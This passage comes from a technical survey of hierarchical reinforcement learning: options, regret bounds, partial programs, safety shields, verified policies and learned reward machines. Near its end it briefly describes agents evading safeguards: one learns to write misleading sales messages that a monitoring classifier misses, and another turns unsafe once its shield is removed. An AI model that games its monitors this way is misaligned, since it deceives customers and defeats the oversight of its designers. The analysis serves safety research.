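where the diameter $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the agent chooses among options instead of actions, the number of decisions $n$ replaces $T$. With options that last nine steps on average, $\sqrt{n/T}$ is a third, and so the bound falls to a third of its old value if nothing else changes.

Usually the diameter does change, because long options can make some states harder to reach. For their comparison, Fruit and Lazaric assume that the options still permit the best policy, that there are no more options than actions, and that no option can run beyond a fixed length. If the options multiply the diameter by $\alpha$, the bound still improves as long as every option has an expected length of more than $(1+\alpha)^2$ steps and the longest isn't too long. This threshold is 4 steps if the diameter stays the same and 9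 if it doubles.

In their example, an agent looks for a target on a $d \times d$ grid. It has four options, one for each direction, and each moves up to $m$ squares and is equally likely to stop after any number of them. For large grids, the regret bound with options, divided by the bound without them, is at most about

$$\left(1+\frac{2m^2}{d}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}$$

On a grid of 400 by 400 squares, this gives:

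| Longest possible move, $m$ | Bound with options ÷ bound without |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 1.99 |

Fruit and Lazaric saw the same pattern in the actual regret on smaller grids. Longer options helped up to a point and then made learning slower than with ordinary moves.

The random stopping matters because a set of options can permit the best policy and still make it harder to find. If each option instead moves exactly $m$ squares, the best policy is still available, but the agent may have no way to reach the neighbouring square except by finding the target and restarting at random. The diameter grows by a factor of $1+m^2$, which is 26 for $m=5$, and no choice of $m$ satisfies the condition.

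Options that can revisit a state before they end have no fixed maximum length, so their bound eventually becomes worse than the bound without options. Fruit and Lazaric don't know whether this is a weakness of their proof or of the options.

With fewer decisions, a reward also takes fewer steps to propagate back through the value table. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) isolates this effect by removing the benefits of exploration, generalisation and transfer. The hierarchical agents still outperformed flat ones on a range of tasks.

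### A better chance of a first success

A partial program can reduce the experience an agent needs to find its first reward. Suppose the only reward lies at the end of one path of ten moves. An agent that picks at random among four moves at each step completes the path with probability $1/4^{10}$, or about once in a million tries. If the program leaves only two moves at each step, including the correct one, the probability is $1/2^{10}$, or once in 1,024 tries. At ten moves per try, the first success takes about ten million moves on average without the program and about ten thousand with it.

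When several paths lead to the reward, success is more likely both with and without the constraint, but the ratio between the two probabilities can stay the same. In an open grid with the goal five squares to the right and five squares down, 252 different ten-move paths reach it. Ten random moves in four directions end there about once in 4,161 tries. If the program allows only right and down, they end there about once in four tries.

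Longer moves can have the same effect as fewer choices. With four options that each cover two squares, the single path takes five decisions, so the probability is $1/4^5$, again one in 1,024.

The saving multiplies with each step, so it can be far larger than the saving from a smaller table. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which a learner without the hierarchy has an expected regret that grows at least in proportion to $2^{W/2}$, a factor of 1,024 for $W=20$. A learner with the right hierarchy has to plan only at steps 0 and $W+1$. These tasks are designed to be hard, and ordinary tasks may offer much smaller savings. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) finds that in deterministic problems with sparse rewards, skills (multi-step actions) help less when solutions are less compressible,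 which roughly means they are harder to describe briefly using a few repeated pieces.

### Correct options that slow learning down

Options can also make exploration worse, even if they are all correct. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) used a grid of 104 squares in four rooms, with a single reward near the corner of the last room. They gave one agent its four ordinary moves plus four options, each of which took the best route to one of the doorways. This agent learned more slowly than plain Q-learning.

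This happens because all Q-values are 0 before the first reward, so the agent chooses at random. Four of its eight choices are now options, each of which takes it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. Suppose the agent is at a doorway exactly five steps away and moves never slip. The probability that it follows a particular five-step route to the goal is $1/4^5$, or one in 1,024, with only the ordinary moves, and $1/8^5$, or one in 32,768, with the options added.

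The options helped when Jong and colleagues made them unavailable in the room with the goal, or introduced them only after 20 episodes. But making them unavailable in the goal room requires the designer to know which room that is, and introducing them late means they can't help at the start, when exploration is hardest.

Another way to avoid random wandering is to start with estimates of each action's value that are too high, so the agent tries every action until experience lowers its estimate. This removed both the harm and the benefit. Jong and colleagues gave one agent an option that led straight to the goal from anywhere. It learned no faster than plain Q-learning, because it first had to discover that the other choices were no better.

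The agent learned very quickly when options replaced the ordinary moves. It could use only options outside the last room and only ordinary moves inside it. An option could take it to one of only 4 states, and an ordinary move to one of 24, so it never had to explore most of the grid. The saving remains even when the initial value estimates are high, because the agent can't try the actions that were removed.

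Jong and colleagues also question earlier evidence for options. In several studies, the agent created options partway through training and learned their policies by replaying stored experience. Jong and colleagues repeated this design and included an agent that replayed its experience but created no options. It improved just as much, so replay was responsible for the gain, at least in this grid.

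### Parts that repeat

A building with a hundred identical rooms offers a different kind of saving, because the agent can learn about all of them by exploring a few. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) prove a regret bound for an algorithm that exploits repeated parts of an MDP when those parts have similar rewards and transitions. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* that the size of one part replaces the size of the whole state space in this bound. With 100 rooms of 25 squares each, that means 25 states instead of 2,500. The algorithm doesn't learn a hierarchical policy, so the saving comes from pooling experience and not from committing to subtasks.

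Jonsson and colleagues study the harder case where the agent learns both the subtasks and how to choose between them at once. The agent is told in advance that all rooms follow the same rules. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, as when only reaching the goal is rewarded, their bound on the number of episodes is smaller than the bound for a comparable flat learner by a factor equal to the number of rooms. If the total reward can be larger, their bound is smaller only when the number of rooms exceeds the square of the number of steps in a subtask, which is more than 100 rooms for 10-step subtasks.

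The proof requires any policy that nearly solves a subtask to end in nearly the same place as the best policy and collect nearly the same real reward. A subtask with two endings, worth 1 and 0.99, breaks this condition. As in the two-exit problem, an agent that chooses the second ending has almost solved the subtask but may be on the wrong side of the building. In all the cases that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy the condition, each subtask is certain to end in a single state.

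The experiments tested the theory on grids of 3×3-square rooms, with between 4 and 324 rooms. Each learner stopped once it could certify that its policy was nearly optimal, which for the hierarchical learner meant nearly as good as the best policy its subtasks allow. The number of episodes this took grew roughly with the square root of the number of rooms for the hierarchical learner. It grew much faster for the flat learner, which became too slow to run at 121 rooms. With only a few rooms, the hierarchical learner found a good policy in fewer episodes, but the flat learner could certify its policy sooner. The experiments used only three random seeds, and the rooms were identical by design.

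### The price of a wrong constraint

Suppose a designer's program excludes the best policy. The agent with the program earns 90 points per episode from the start. A free learner earns nothing for 1,000 episodes and 100 points per episode afterwards:

| Episodes | Total with the program | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 450,000 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
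| 20,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,900,000 |

The totals are equal at episode 10,000, and the free learner leads from then on. The break-even point is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{100}{100-90} = 10{,}000$$

How long the free learner takes to catch up depends heavily on how bad the mistake is. It would need 100,000 episodes if the program allowed 99 points per episode, but only 2,000 if the program allowed 50. A designer whose robot will run for 5,000 episodes should prefer the flawed program that earns 90 points per episode.

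Fruit and Lazaric prove a general version for options. If $\rho^*$ is the best average reward per step in the original task, and $\rho^*_O$ the best that the options permit, then after $T$ steps and $n$ decisions

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{Regret}_O(n) + T\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)$$

The first term is the loss from learning to use the options. Under UCRL's bound, it grows roughly with the square root of $n$, so the average loss per decision shrinks. The second term is the loss from what the options exclude, which grows by the same amount at every step regardless of training. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses the same formula to motivate a new algorithm, and notes that the first term will typically shrink faster than in the original task because there are far fewer decisions.

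A designer may not notice that her program rules out the best policy, because a learning curve that levels off at 90 looks the same whether the best possible score is 90 or 100. To find out, she has to train an agent without the constraint, which uses up the experience the program was supposed to save. Dietterich made this comparison on the harder taxi task, where plain Q-learning eventually overtook MAXQ.

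Structure that suits each part of a task can still be wrong for the whole. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* gives examples of tasks that are formally compatible with a hierarchy, but where a learner that uses it loses reward in proportion to the episode's length.

### Ways to loosen the constraint

The simplest remedy is to keep the ordinary actions alongside the options, which reduces the second term of the regret formula to 0. But Jong and colleagues found that the agent then has to explore the ordinary actions again, and that the options may lead it away from the reward.

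An agent can also interrupt an option before it ends. At every step, it compares the value of continuing with that of the best alternative, and switches if the alternative is better. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent that plans with whole options and then interrupts them can do better than by following its plan to the end. Suppose the taxi has picked up a passenger at Red and driven one of the seven squares to Blue when the passenger decides to go back to Red. If the taxi finishes the trip to Blue first, it needs six more moves, then seven back and a Putdown, and earns $20 - 14 = 6$. If it turns round at once, it needs one move and a Putdown, and earns 18.

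To decide when to interrupt an option, the agent needs a value for each option in every state along the way, not just where options start or end. This reduces the saving in table size. Early in training, wrong values can also make the agent abandon a good option halfway. The agent can switch only to choices on its list, so it still can't take the best route if no option leads to it and the agent has no ordinary moves.

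For MAXQ, Dietterich describes a similar remedy called non-hierarchical execution. The agent learns with the hierarchy as before, but when acting it returns to the root after every step and works out the best action again, instead of waiting for the current subtask to end. He compares this to the improvement step of policy iteration, and his experiments showed that it works. The taxi can react as soon as the passenger changes his mind. However, the agent needs good values in the middle of subtasks too, and it has to repeat the calculation at each step. The method also doesn't fix the two-exit room problem, because the only choice at the root is still "leave the room", and the values inside that subtask are still higher for the nearer exit.

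The designer can also treat her program as a first guess that data can outweigh. Suppose the program implies that going left is worth 0, and she gives this guess the weight of 20 observations. The true value is 10. The estimate after $n$ tries is then, on average,

$$\frac{20 \times 0 + n \times 10}{20 + n}$$

which is 5 after 20 tries and 9 after 180. If going right is worth 6, the agent needs more than 30 tries before left looks better, and it will never make them if it always takes the action with the higher estimate. Some of its exploration has to go against the program. A soft prior of this kind therefore can't guarantee that the agent avoids an action, and it loses part of the saving that comes from never trying bad ones. The designer also has to choose the weight. A small one saves little experience, and a large one makes her mistakes slow to correct. Potential-based shaping belongs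 to the same family, because a bad potential wastes experience but leaves the best policy unchanged.

### A physics program for a robot

Recent work uses the word "prior" for quite different mechanisms. Li, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Physics-Informed Symbolic Program Priors for Zero-Shot Wireless Indoor Navigation*, wrote a short program for a robot that has to find a radio transmitter in an unfamiliar building. It contains three facts about radio waves:

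- A wave can travel the same path in reverse, so the robot can usually follow the strongest signal back to its source. The program does this without any learning when the signal arrives directly or after one reflection.
- The signal gets stronger closer to the transmitter. After two or more reflections, a neural network chooses the direction, but the program checks its choice. If the last move made the signal stronger, the new direction must be within 10 degrees of that move. Otherwise it must be within 10 degrees of the opposite direction.
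- On a good route, the number of reflections never rises. If it does, the program ends the training episode.

When the network picks a direction that the second rule doesn't allow, the robot takes a random permitted direction instead, and the learning algorithm adjusts the cost to correct for the swap. This makes the rule a hard constraint during training. If the rule were wrong in some building, the robot wouldn't collect the data that could reveal the error.

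The table gives the length of the robot's route in unseen buildings, as a multiple of the shortest possible route:

| Version | Direct signal | One reflection | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with exploration instead of a learned network | 1.01 | 1.45 | 3.83 |
| Program and network | 1.01 | 1.41 | 2.60 |
| The same, without the signal-strength rule | 1.02 | 1.46 | 4.62 |
| The same, without the reflection rule | 1.02 | 1.47 | 3.90 |

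In the easy cases, the program alone did almost as well as the program combined with a learned network. In the hardest case, the combination was clearly best, while a network trained without any of the rules averaged about 4.9. Removing one rule from the combination made it slightly worse than the program alone, and removing the other made it much worse, so learning helped only when both rules were in place.

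The program also shortened training. Over the 15 training buildings, the robot with the program used about 120 GPU hours and the plain network about 355. The reduction was 27% in the first building and 83% in the last. These figures need some caution because the plain network followed a different schedule, which returned to earlier tasks to keep it from forgetting them. In four buildings it also used the full limit of 1,000 episodes on every task, so the experiment doesn't show how much training it would have needed to match the robot with the program.

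### A prior that the agent learns for itself

*Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) learns its prior from the agent's own past experience instead of getting it from a designer. The agent trains a second network on that experience to suggest promising actions. For each state, this network proposes ten actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. Training then improves the policy in the usual way while also pulling it towards that action.

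The strength of the pull toward the prior starts at 1 and shrinks by 3% every 20,000 steps. It is about 0.74 after 200,000 steps, 0.22 after a million and 0.05 after two million. The prior therefore fades on a fixed schedule, whether or not the data support it. A second adjustment strengthens the pull when it conflicts with the direction suggested by the value estimates. This is the opposite of letting the data override the prior, although it may be sensible early on, when the estimates are poor.

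Gao and colleagues added the method to two standard algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, and tested it on eight simulated control tasks with ten random seeds. The table shows the average gain in reward over the original algorithm:

| Training steps | Gain over TD3 | Gain over DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 51.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| 2,000,000 | 26.0% | 63.9% |

With TD3, the gain was largest early in training, as one would expect from a prior that saves experience. With DDPG, it was largest at the end, when the pull had almost disappeared. The averages also hide large differences. On a task with a four-legged walker, the agent with the prior scored 1,070 against TD3's 1,308 after 200,000 steps, but 6,672 against 5,697 after two million. The experiment is good evidence that guidance can help and later fade away, but we can learn little from it about a designer's program, which could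 be wrong in ways that a summary of the agent's own experience is not.

### The designer's hours

All these comparisons measure episodes, steps or computing time, but not the work of the person who supplied the structure. Jong and colleagues gave their agents the correct doorways. The hierarchical learner of Jonsson and colleagues starts with the division into rooms, the list of subtasks and a reward for each. Li and colleagues argue that earlier ways of building physics into a learner require a lot of manual work and that short programs are easier to write, but they don't report how long theirs took to write. Their robot also relied on already trained networks, designed by other researchers, for mapping and avoiding obstacles.

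Reuse makes this omission less serious. The radio program was used unchanged in 15 training buildings and 6 test buildings, so the writing time per building could be small even if the program took weeks to write. A program written for a single task has to justify all of its writing time on that task.

Developing the program also uses training experience, because a designer rarely gets it right the first time. Published learning curves leave out the steps spent training versions that she later revised. If she had to train ten versions of the maze program, each for as long as Parr and Russell's needed, the speedup would fall from 33 to about 3.

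## Can a structural constraint keep a learning agent safe?

If a designer leaves an action out of a program, the agent can't take it, however much reward it would bring. A penalty in the reward is weaker, because the agent may have to cause the harm many times before it learns to avoid it. But a designer who calls a constrained agent "safe" could be making any of three claims:

- Every completion of the program avoids a stated harm.
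- The agent also avoids that harm while it is still learning.
- The agent ends up doing what the designer wanted.

The designer can sometimes prove the claims about harm and still be disappointed with how the agent behaves. For example, the mail robot that waited instead of patrolling never broke a rule of its program.

### What a safe program has to rule out

Every completion is safe if no sequence of permitted choices can reach a forbidden state, whatever the environment does along the way. To achieve this, the designer usually has to remove more than the actions that cause harm directly. Take a taxi that must never end up in the river:

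| Place | Action | Where the taxi may end up |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Wait | Square |
| Square | Drive on | Street |
| Street | Turn back | Square |
| Street | Turn into the lane | Lane |
| Lane (one-way) | Drive on | Ramp |
| Ramp (icy) | Brake | Ramp or river |
| Ramp (icy) | Accelerate | River |

The designer can find the safe places by working backwards from the river:

1. On the ramp, both actions may put the taxi in the river, so the ramp is unsafe.
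2. The only move from the lane leads to the ramp, so the lane is unsafe too.
3. From the street the taxi can turn back to the square, where it can wait forever. Both places are safe, and the calculation ends.

Once the taxi turns into the lane, it has no safe way out. The turn looks harmless because the lane is dry and no single move from there leads to the river. If the designer bans only the actions that can end in the river, the program still allows this turn, and the taxi has no permitted action when it reaches the ramp.

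In general, let $W_0$ contain every state that is not forbidden. The calculation repeats

$$W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible outcomes in } W_i\}$$

until the set stops shrinking. A safe program starts inside the final set $W$ and permits only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$. Probabilities play no part, so braking on the ramp counts as unsafe even if the taxi slides only once in a million tries. If a rule depends on the program's memory, the same calculation works on pairs of environment state and program state.

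A program whose completions are all safe also keeps the agent safe during training, as long as it is in force from the first step. This holds even though a learner changes its choices from one visit to the next and so doesn't follow any single completion. If some mixture of choices could lead to the river, we could cut the loops out of that route until it visited each joint state at most once. A single completion could then follow it, so not all completions would be safe.

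None of this makes the taxi useful. Suppose the designer wants it to pick up people on the street and gives it a point each time it arrives there. Stopping for a passenger takes time and earns no points, so the taxi learns to shuttle between the square and the street without picking anyone up. It still never goes near the river, in training or afterwards.

### How to build a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield automatically from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment, so the designer doesn't have to do the backward calculation by hand.

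The rule is a temporal logic formula whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "The tank never runs dry" is such a rule, but "the parcel eventually arrives" isn't, because the parcel could always arrive later. This kind of shield can therefore prevent a stated harm but can't make the agent complete its task.

The abstract model is a finite description of how the environment may behave. It can leave out most details, but it must allow everything the real environment can do. If it also allows things that can't happen, the shield is more cautious than necessary.

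In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The algorithm treats this as a game in which the environment chooses the flow and the controller chooses the valve setting. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule. The game has 602 states, and a backward calculation like the one for the taxi finds the states from which the controller can always win. The resulting shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. It also stops the controller from closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres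 before the valve may open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if a violation could follow under the abstract model. The proof covers only environments that fit the model, because the controller automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes. The proof therefore doesn't cover a tank that fills at 3 litres a second.

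### Filtering choices or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions. The agent then learns in a new MDP without the unsafe actions, so any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges.

In the second arrangement, the agent proposes an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. This works even for an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from a proposal that it never carried out:

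- The agent can receive a penalty for the unsafe proposal. It then learns to avoid such proposals, but with no guarantee that it will avoid all of them.
- The agent can credit the unsafe proposal with the reward for the replacement. It may then go on making unsafe proposals, because they turn out well.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield selects the first safe one.

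They tested shields in four settings. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, learners with and without shields found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the score stayed about the same.

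Tests on a grid with a moving opponent show that the way a shield corrects a learner's actions can reduce its reward. Only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. The other shielded learners were just as safe but settled on worse paths.

These tasks suited the method because their safety-relevant parts were simple and the designers could model them accurately. A newer test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a similar advantage, since software wrote the model automatically from the code of a grid world. On a map with lava and slippery ground, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents.

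### When every action carries some risk

On slippery ground there may be no completely safe action, and a shield that demands one would block everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. If $p(a)$ is the probability of eventual harm after action $a$, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on, the shield permits $a$ when

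$$\delta\,p(a) \le \min_{a'} p(a')$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows only actions at most twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$, it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing.

They tried this on Pac-Man, with a model of the ghosts learned from observation and a shield that looked ten steps ahead. A game ends when Pac-Man has collected every dot or a ghost catches him, so the reported win rates also show how often the ghosts caught him during training:

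| Maze | Ghosts | Caught, no shield | Caught, with shield | Score, no shield | Score, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 96% | 16% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6 | 2 | 96% | 60% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 99% | 93% | −221 | −41 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 100% | 100% | −129 | 340 |

The shield raised the score in every maze, partly because being caught loses 500 points. But with three or four ghosts it rarely or never prevented a loss, since looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

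*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing each action with the safest one gives no guarantee about a whole run. In its example, even the safest behaviour ends badly with probability 0.1, and the agent can take an optional 10% risk on each of two earlier steps. Taking one of these risks gives a total of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, which is less than twice 0.1, so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits it. Because the shield checks each step separately, it permits both risks, and the total rises to $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$.

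Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the usual kind can fully solve this problem. In a taxi version of their proof, the taxi goes down one of two roads, each with probability 0.5. Each road has a shortcut that always ends in the river, and the rule allows a probability of at most 0.5 of ending there. A policy that takes the shortcut only on the north road or only on the south road obeys the rule, but one that takes both shortcuts breaks it.

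When the taxi is about to take the shortcut on the north road, the shield has no information about what the taxi would have done on the south road. If the shield blocks the shortcut on either road, it interferes with a policy that obeys the rule. If it blocks neither, it allows a policy that breaks the rule. With a limit of zero, this conflict disappears, and a shield can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

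The argument for safety during training also fails here, because a learner that combines choices from the two acceptable policies may be unsafe even though each policy is safe on its own. Heck and colleagues instead build shields that start strict and permit more as they record what the agent tries to do. The shield can change only between episodes, because a mid-episode update could let an unsafe policy through.

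### When nobody has an exact model

A shield needs transition probabilities, which the designer often has to estimate. Suppose a taxi has driven down a slope 100 times without sliding. The observed rate of sliding is 0, but a taxi with a true rate of 3% would still complete 100 runs without sliding about 5% of the time.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore replace each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, and assume its worst value. They report that shields built on single estimates can violate the safety limit, while their own shields stayed within it and allowed more reward as the amount of data grew.

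Their shield also keeps a budget for the probability of a violation. Suppose the budget is 5% and the slope may cause a slide into the river with probability 3%. If the taxi gets down safely, the budget that remains is

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.03}{0.97} \approx 0.021$$

This is too little for a second slope. The agent divides the budget among the possible outcomes in advance, which gives the shield the information it lacked in the two-road example. The taxi must reserve its budget for one road before a random outcome determines where it goes, so the shield can permit either acceptable policy and still rule out the bad one.

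The data for this shield have to come from earlier runs or a simulator, and the shield can't make those runs safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by updating the model, the shield and the policy together while the agent explores. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, also learn the model, including its states. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, use a learned estimate of future harm instead of a model. Their bound on the expected harm depends on the estimate's accuracy.

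When the agent can't tell which state it is in, a shield has to restrict it to actions that are safe in every state that fits its observations, which can leave very few. Even so, Carr, Junges and colleagues found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) that a well-integrated shield could speed up learning and improve the final policy on difficult tasks with sparse rewards.

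### Proofs about a finished policy

A designer can also let the agent learn freely and check the result before using it. Neural networks are hard to check, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate the network, much as the 2018 racing programs were trained to imitate one. The tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests.

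VIPER pays most attention to states where a mistake would be costly. It weights each state by the difference between the value of the best action and that of the worst:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the best action is worth 10 everywhere, a square where the worst move is worth 8 gets a weight of 2, and a square beside the river, where the worst move is worth −100, gets 110. This weighting keeps the tree small. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a method that weighted all mistakes equally.

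What Bastani and colleagues proved was different in each task:

| Task | What they proved | Under which model |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong against a wall | The player never loses if the ball starts in the upper half and moves fast enough vertically | Exact rules, with no friction |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps | A linear approximation |
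| Balancing a pole on a cart, with a different tree | From a small region around upright, the pole returns to upright | A polynomial approximation |
| Atari Pong | At five sampled states, small changes in the input don't change the action | None |

The result for Atari Pong doesn't show that the player wins, or even that it plays sensibly. The proof for simplified Pong is much stronger. The first tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games, but the checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate fixes, adding a node to the tree and lengthening the paddle, and with either one they could prove that the player never loses.

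A tree that software can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's deeper trees for this. The checks also come after training, so they can't prevent harm during it.

### Proofs during training

REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, keeps a proof in force throughout training. It combines a neural network $f$ with a simple program $g$ that serves as the shield. The proof for $g$ rests on a set of states $\phi$ that contains every starting state and no forbidden state, and that $g$ can never leave. The agent then acts according to

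$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if every possible result of } f(s) \text{ lies in } \phi \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the river example, $\phi$ could contain the square and the street, and $g$ could be "turn back, then wait". If the network outputs a turn into the lane, the program takes over. The agent is safe whatever the network has learned, so nobody has to verify the network. The best available tools couldn't verify any of the networks in these experiments within half an hour.

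A fixed shield can be too conservative. REVEL therefore alternates between improving the network and the program, as PROPEL does, but each new program must come with its own safety proof. In a cruise-control task, where a car should follow another as closely as possible, REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later than the car with a fixed shield, without crashing.

Anderson and colleagues counted how often two standard algorithms broke the safety rules during training. DDPG had a penalty for violations in its reward, and CPO was specifically designed for safe exploration. The table gives the average number of violations per run in six of the ten tasks:

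| Task | DDPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

REVEL's proofs rule out all such violations if the model is right. Anderson and colleagues built the models by hand from the physics of each task and replaced curves that the checker couldn't handle with upper and lower bounds. Each proof also covers only a limited period of time.

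The protection reduced reward only slightly. REVEL did about as well as DDPG or better in seven of the ten tasks, and it beat a fixed shield in four, two of them by a wide margin. The main drawback was computing time. In eight of the tasks, updating the shield took 87% of the training time on average.

### How a proven guarantee can still fail

The most obvious weakness is that the model may be wrong. If the water tank's gauge reads 5 litres too low, the shield will let the valve open at 98 litres. The designer can allow for such errors by widening the model, which makes the shield more cautious. The shield can also raise an alarm when the environment does something the model excludes, but a gauge that is consistently 5 litres off may never produce an impossible reading.

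The rule can also fail to cover a harm. The rule for Seaquest covered oxygen and surfacing, so the submarine could still run into enemies. A short formal rule is much easier to review than a neural network, but a reviewer still has to notice what is missing. Anderson and colleagues warn that correct safety rules are hard to write and that inexperienced users may feel safer than they are.

Optimisation makes both problems worse. The cruise-control car gets more reward for following more closely, so a good learner will drive as near to the limit as the shield permits. A small error in the limit that would rarely matter to a cautious driver can then matter on every trip. The designer can add a safety margin, add another rule or correct the reward, but she can only fix the faults she notices.

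A shield with a wide safety margin may block actions that the agent needs to explore. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it again afterwards, which accepts more risk. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, keep the safety rule as it is and choose better replacements for blocked actions. Many shields pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, whereas theirs simulates the safe options and takes later reward into account. This improved performance in grid worlds.

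Finally, an agent that learned behind a shield may be dangerous without it. Suppose all Q-values start at 0 and every move gives a reward of -1. The values of the permitted moves fall below 0 as the agent tries them, but a blocked move keeps its initial value. If someone switches off the shield, the blocked move looks like the best one. Carr and colleagues found that their agents remained safe after initial training with a shield, so this failure isn't inevitable. But their result is experimental, and the proof no longer applies once the shield is off.

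### Agents that act through text and software

These methods need a list of forbidden states, a way to recognise the current state, and a finite model that covers everything each action can lead to. Some rules for software agents meet these requirements. If an agent can make payments only through one function, a shield can add up each day's payments and block any that would take the total above £100. The shield doesn't need to track anything else about the agent, including the text it writes.

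An agent that may run any program it writes is much harder to shield. The abstract model must include everything that could happen, and a program could delete or change any file it can access. The shield therefore has to block almost every program unless the designer limits what programs can do, for example by running them on a copy of the files with no network connection. The guarantee then depends on that isolation as well as on the shield.

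Harm through language is harder still to define. There are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The payment shield can handle that many because it can ignore the wording, but a rule such as "don't mislead the customer" depends on the wording, on what is true and on what the customer already believes. The designer could train a classifier to flag misleading messages, but the proof would then cover only messages that the classifier flags. An agent rewarded for sales could learn to write misleading messages that the classifier misses.

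Harmful actions are also harder to identify when they look harmless. Sending a colleague a password may do no damage for months, until someone else reads the message. To work backwards from that damage, as the taxi's designer did from the river, a designer would need a model of what everyone who might see the password could do with it.

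## Can the structure be discovered by the agent or written by a language model?

All the methods described so far require a person to supply the structure by writing the machine, naming the subtasks or defining the events. This can take more work than a single task is worth.

The agent could instead discover the structure from its own experience. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code, could also write it. A third option is for the designer to write a short program and have a language model make the decisions it leaves open. Each approach needs a way to tell good structure from bad.

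### Learning a reward machine from its mistakes

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider it impractical to write hierarchies of reward machines by hand, so their method, LHRM, learns them from traces, which are lists of the events the agent observed during an episode. The agent also observes whether the task is complete, has failed or is still in progress, but not why.

Suppose that making a plank requires wood and then a visit to the toolshed, and that stepping into lava ends the episode. Learning could go like this:

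1. The agent starts with a machine that has three states (start, success and failure) and no transitions.
2. It explores until it has completed the task several times. In each of these traces, wood comes before the toolshed. A logic solver looks for a machine that recognises them all as successes, and finds "succeed on reaching the toolshed".
3. The agent later visits the toolshed without wood. The machine signals success, but the task is still open. The agent stores this trace as a counterexample and runs the solver again, which now finds "succeed on finding wood".
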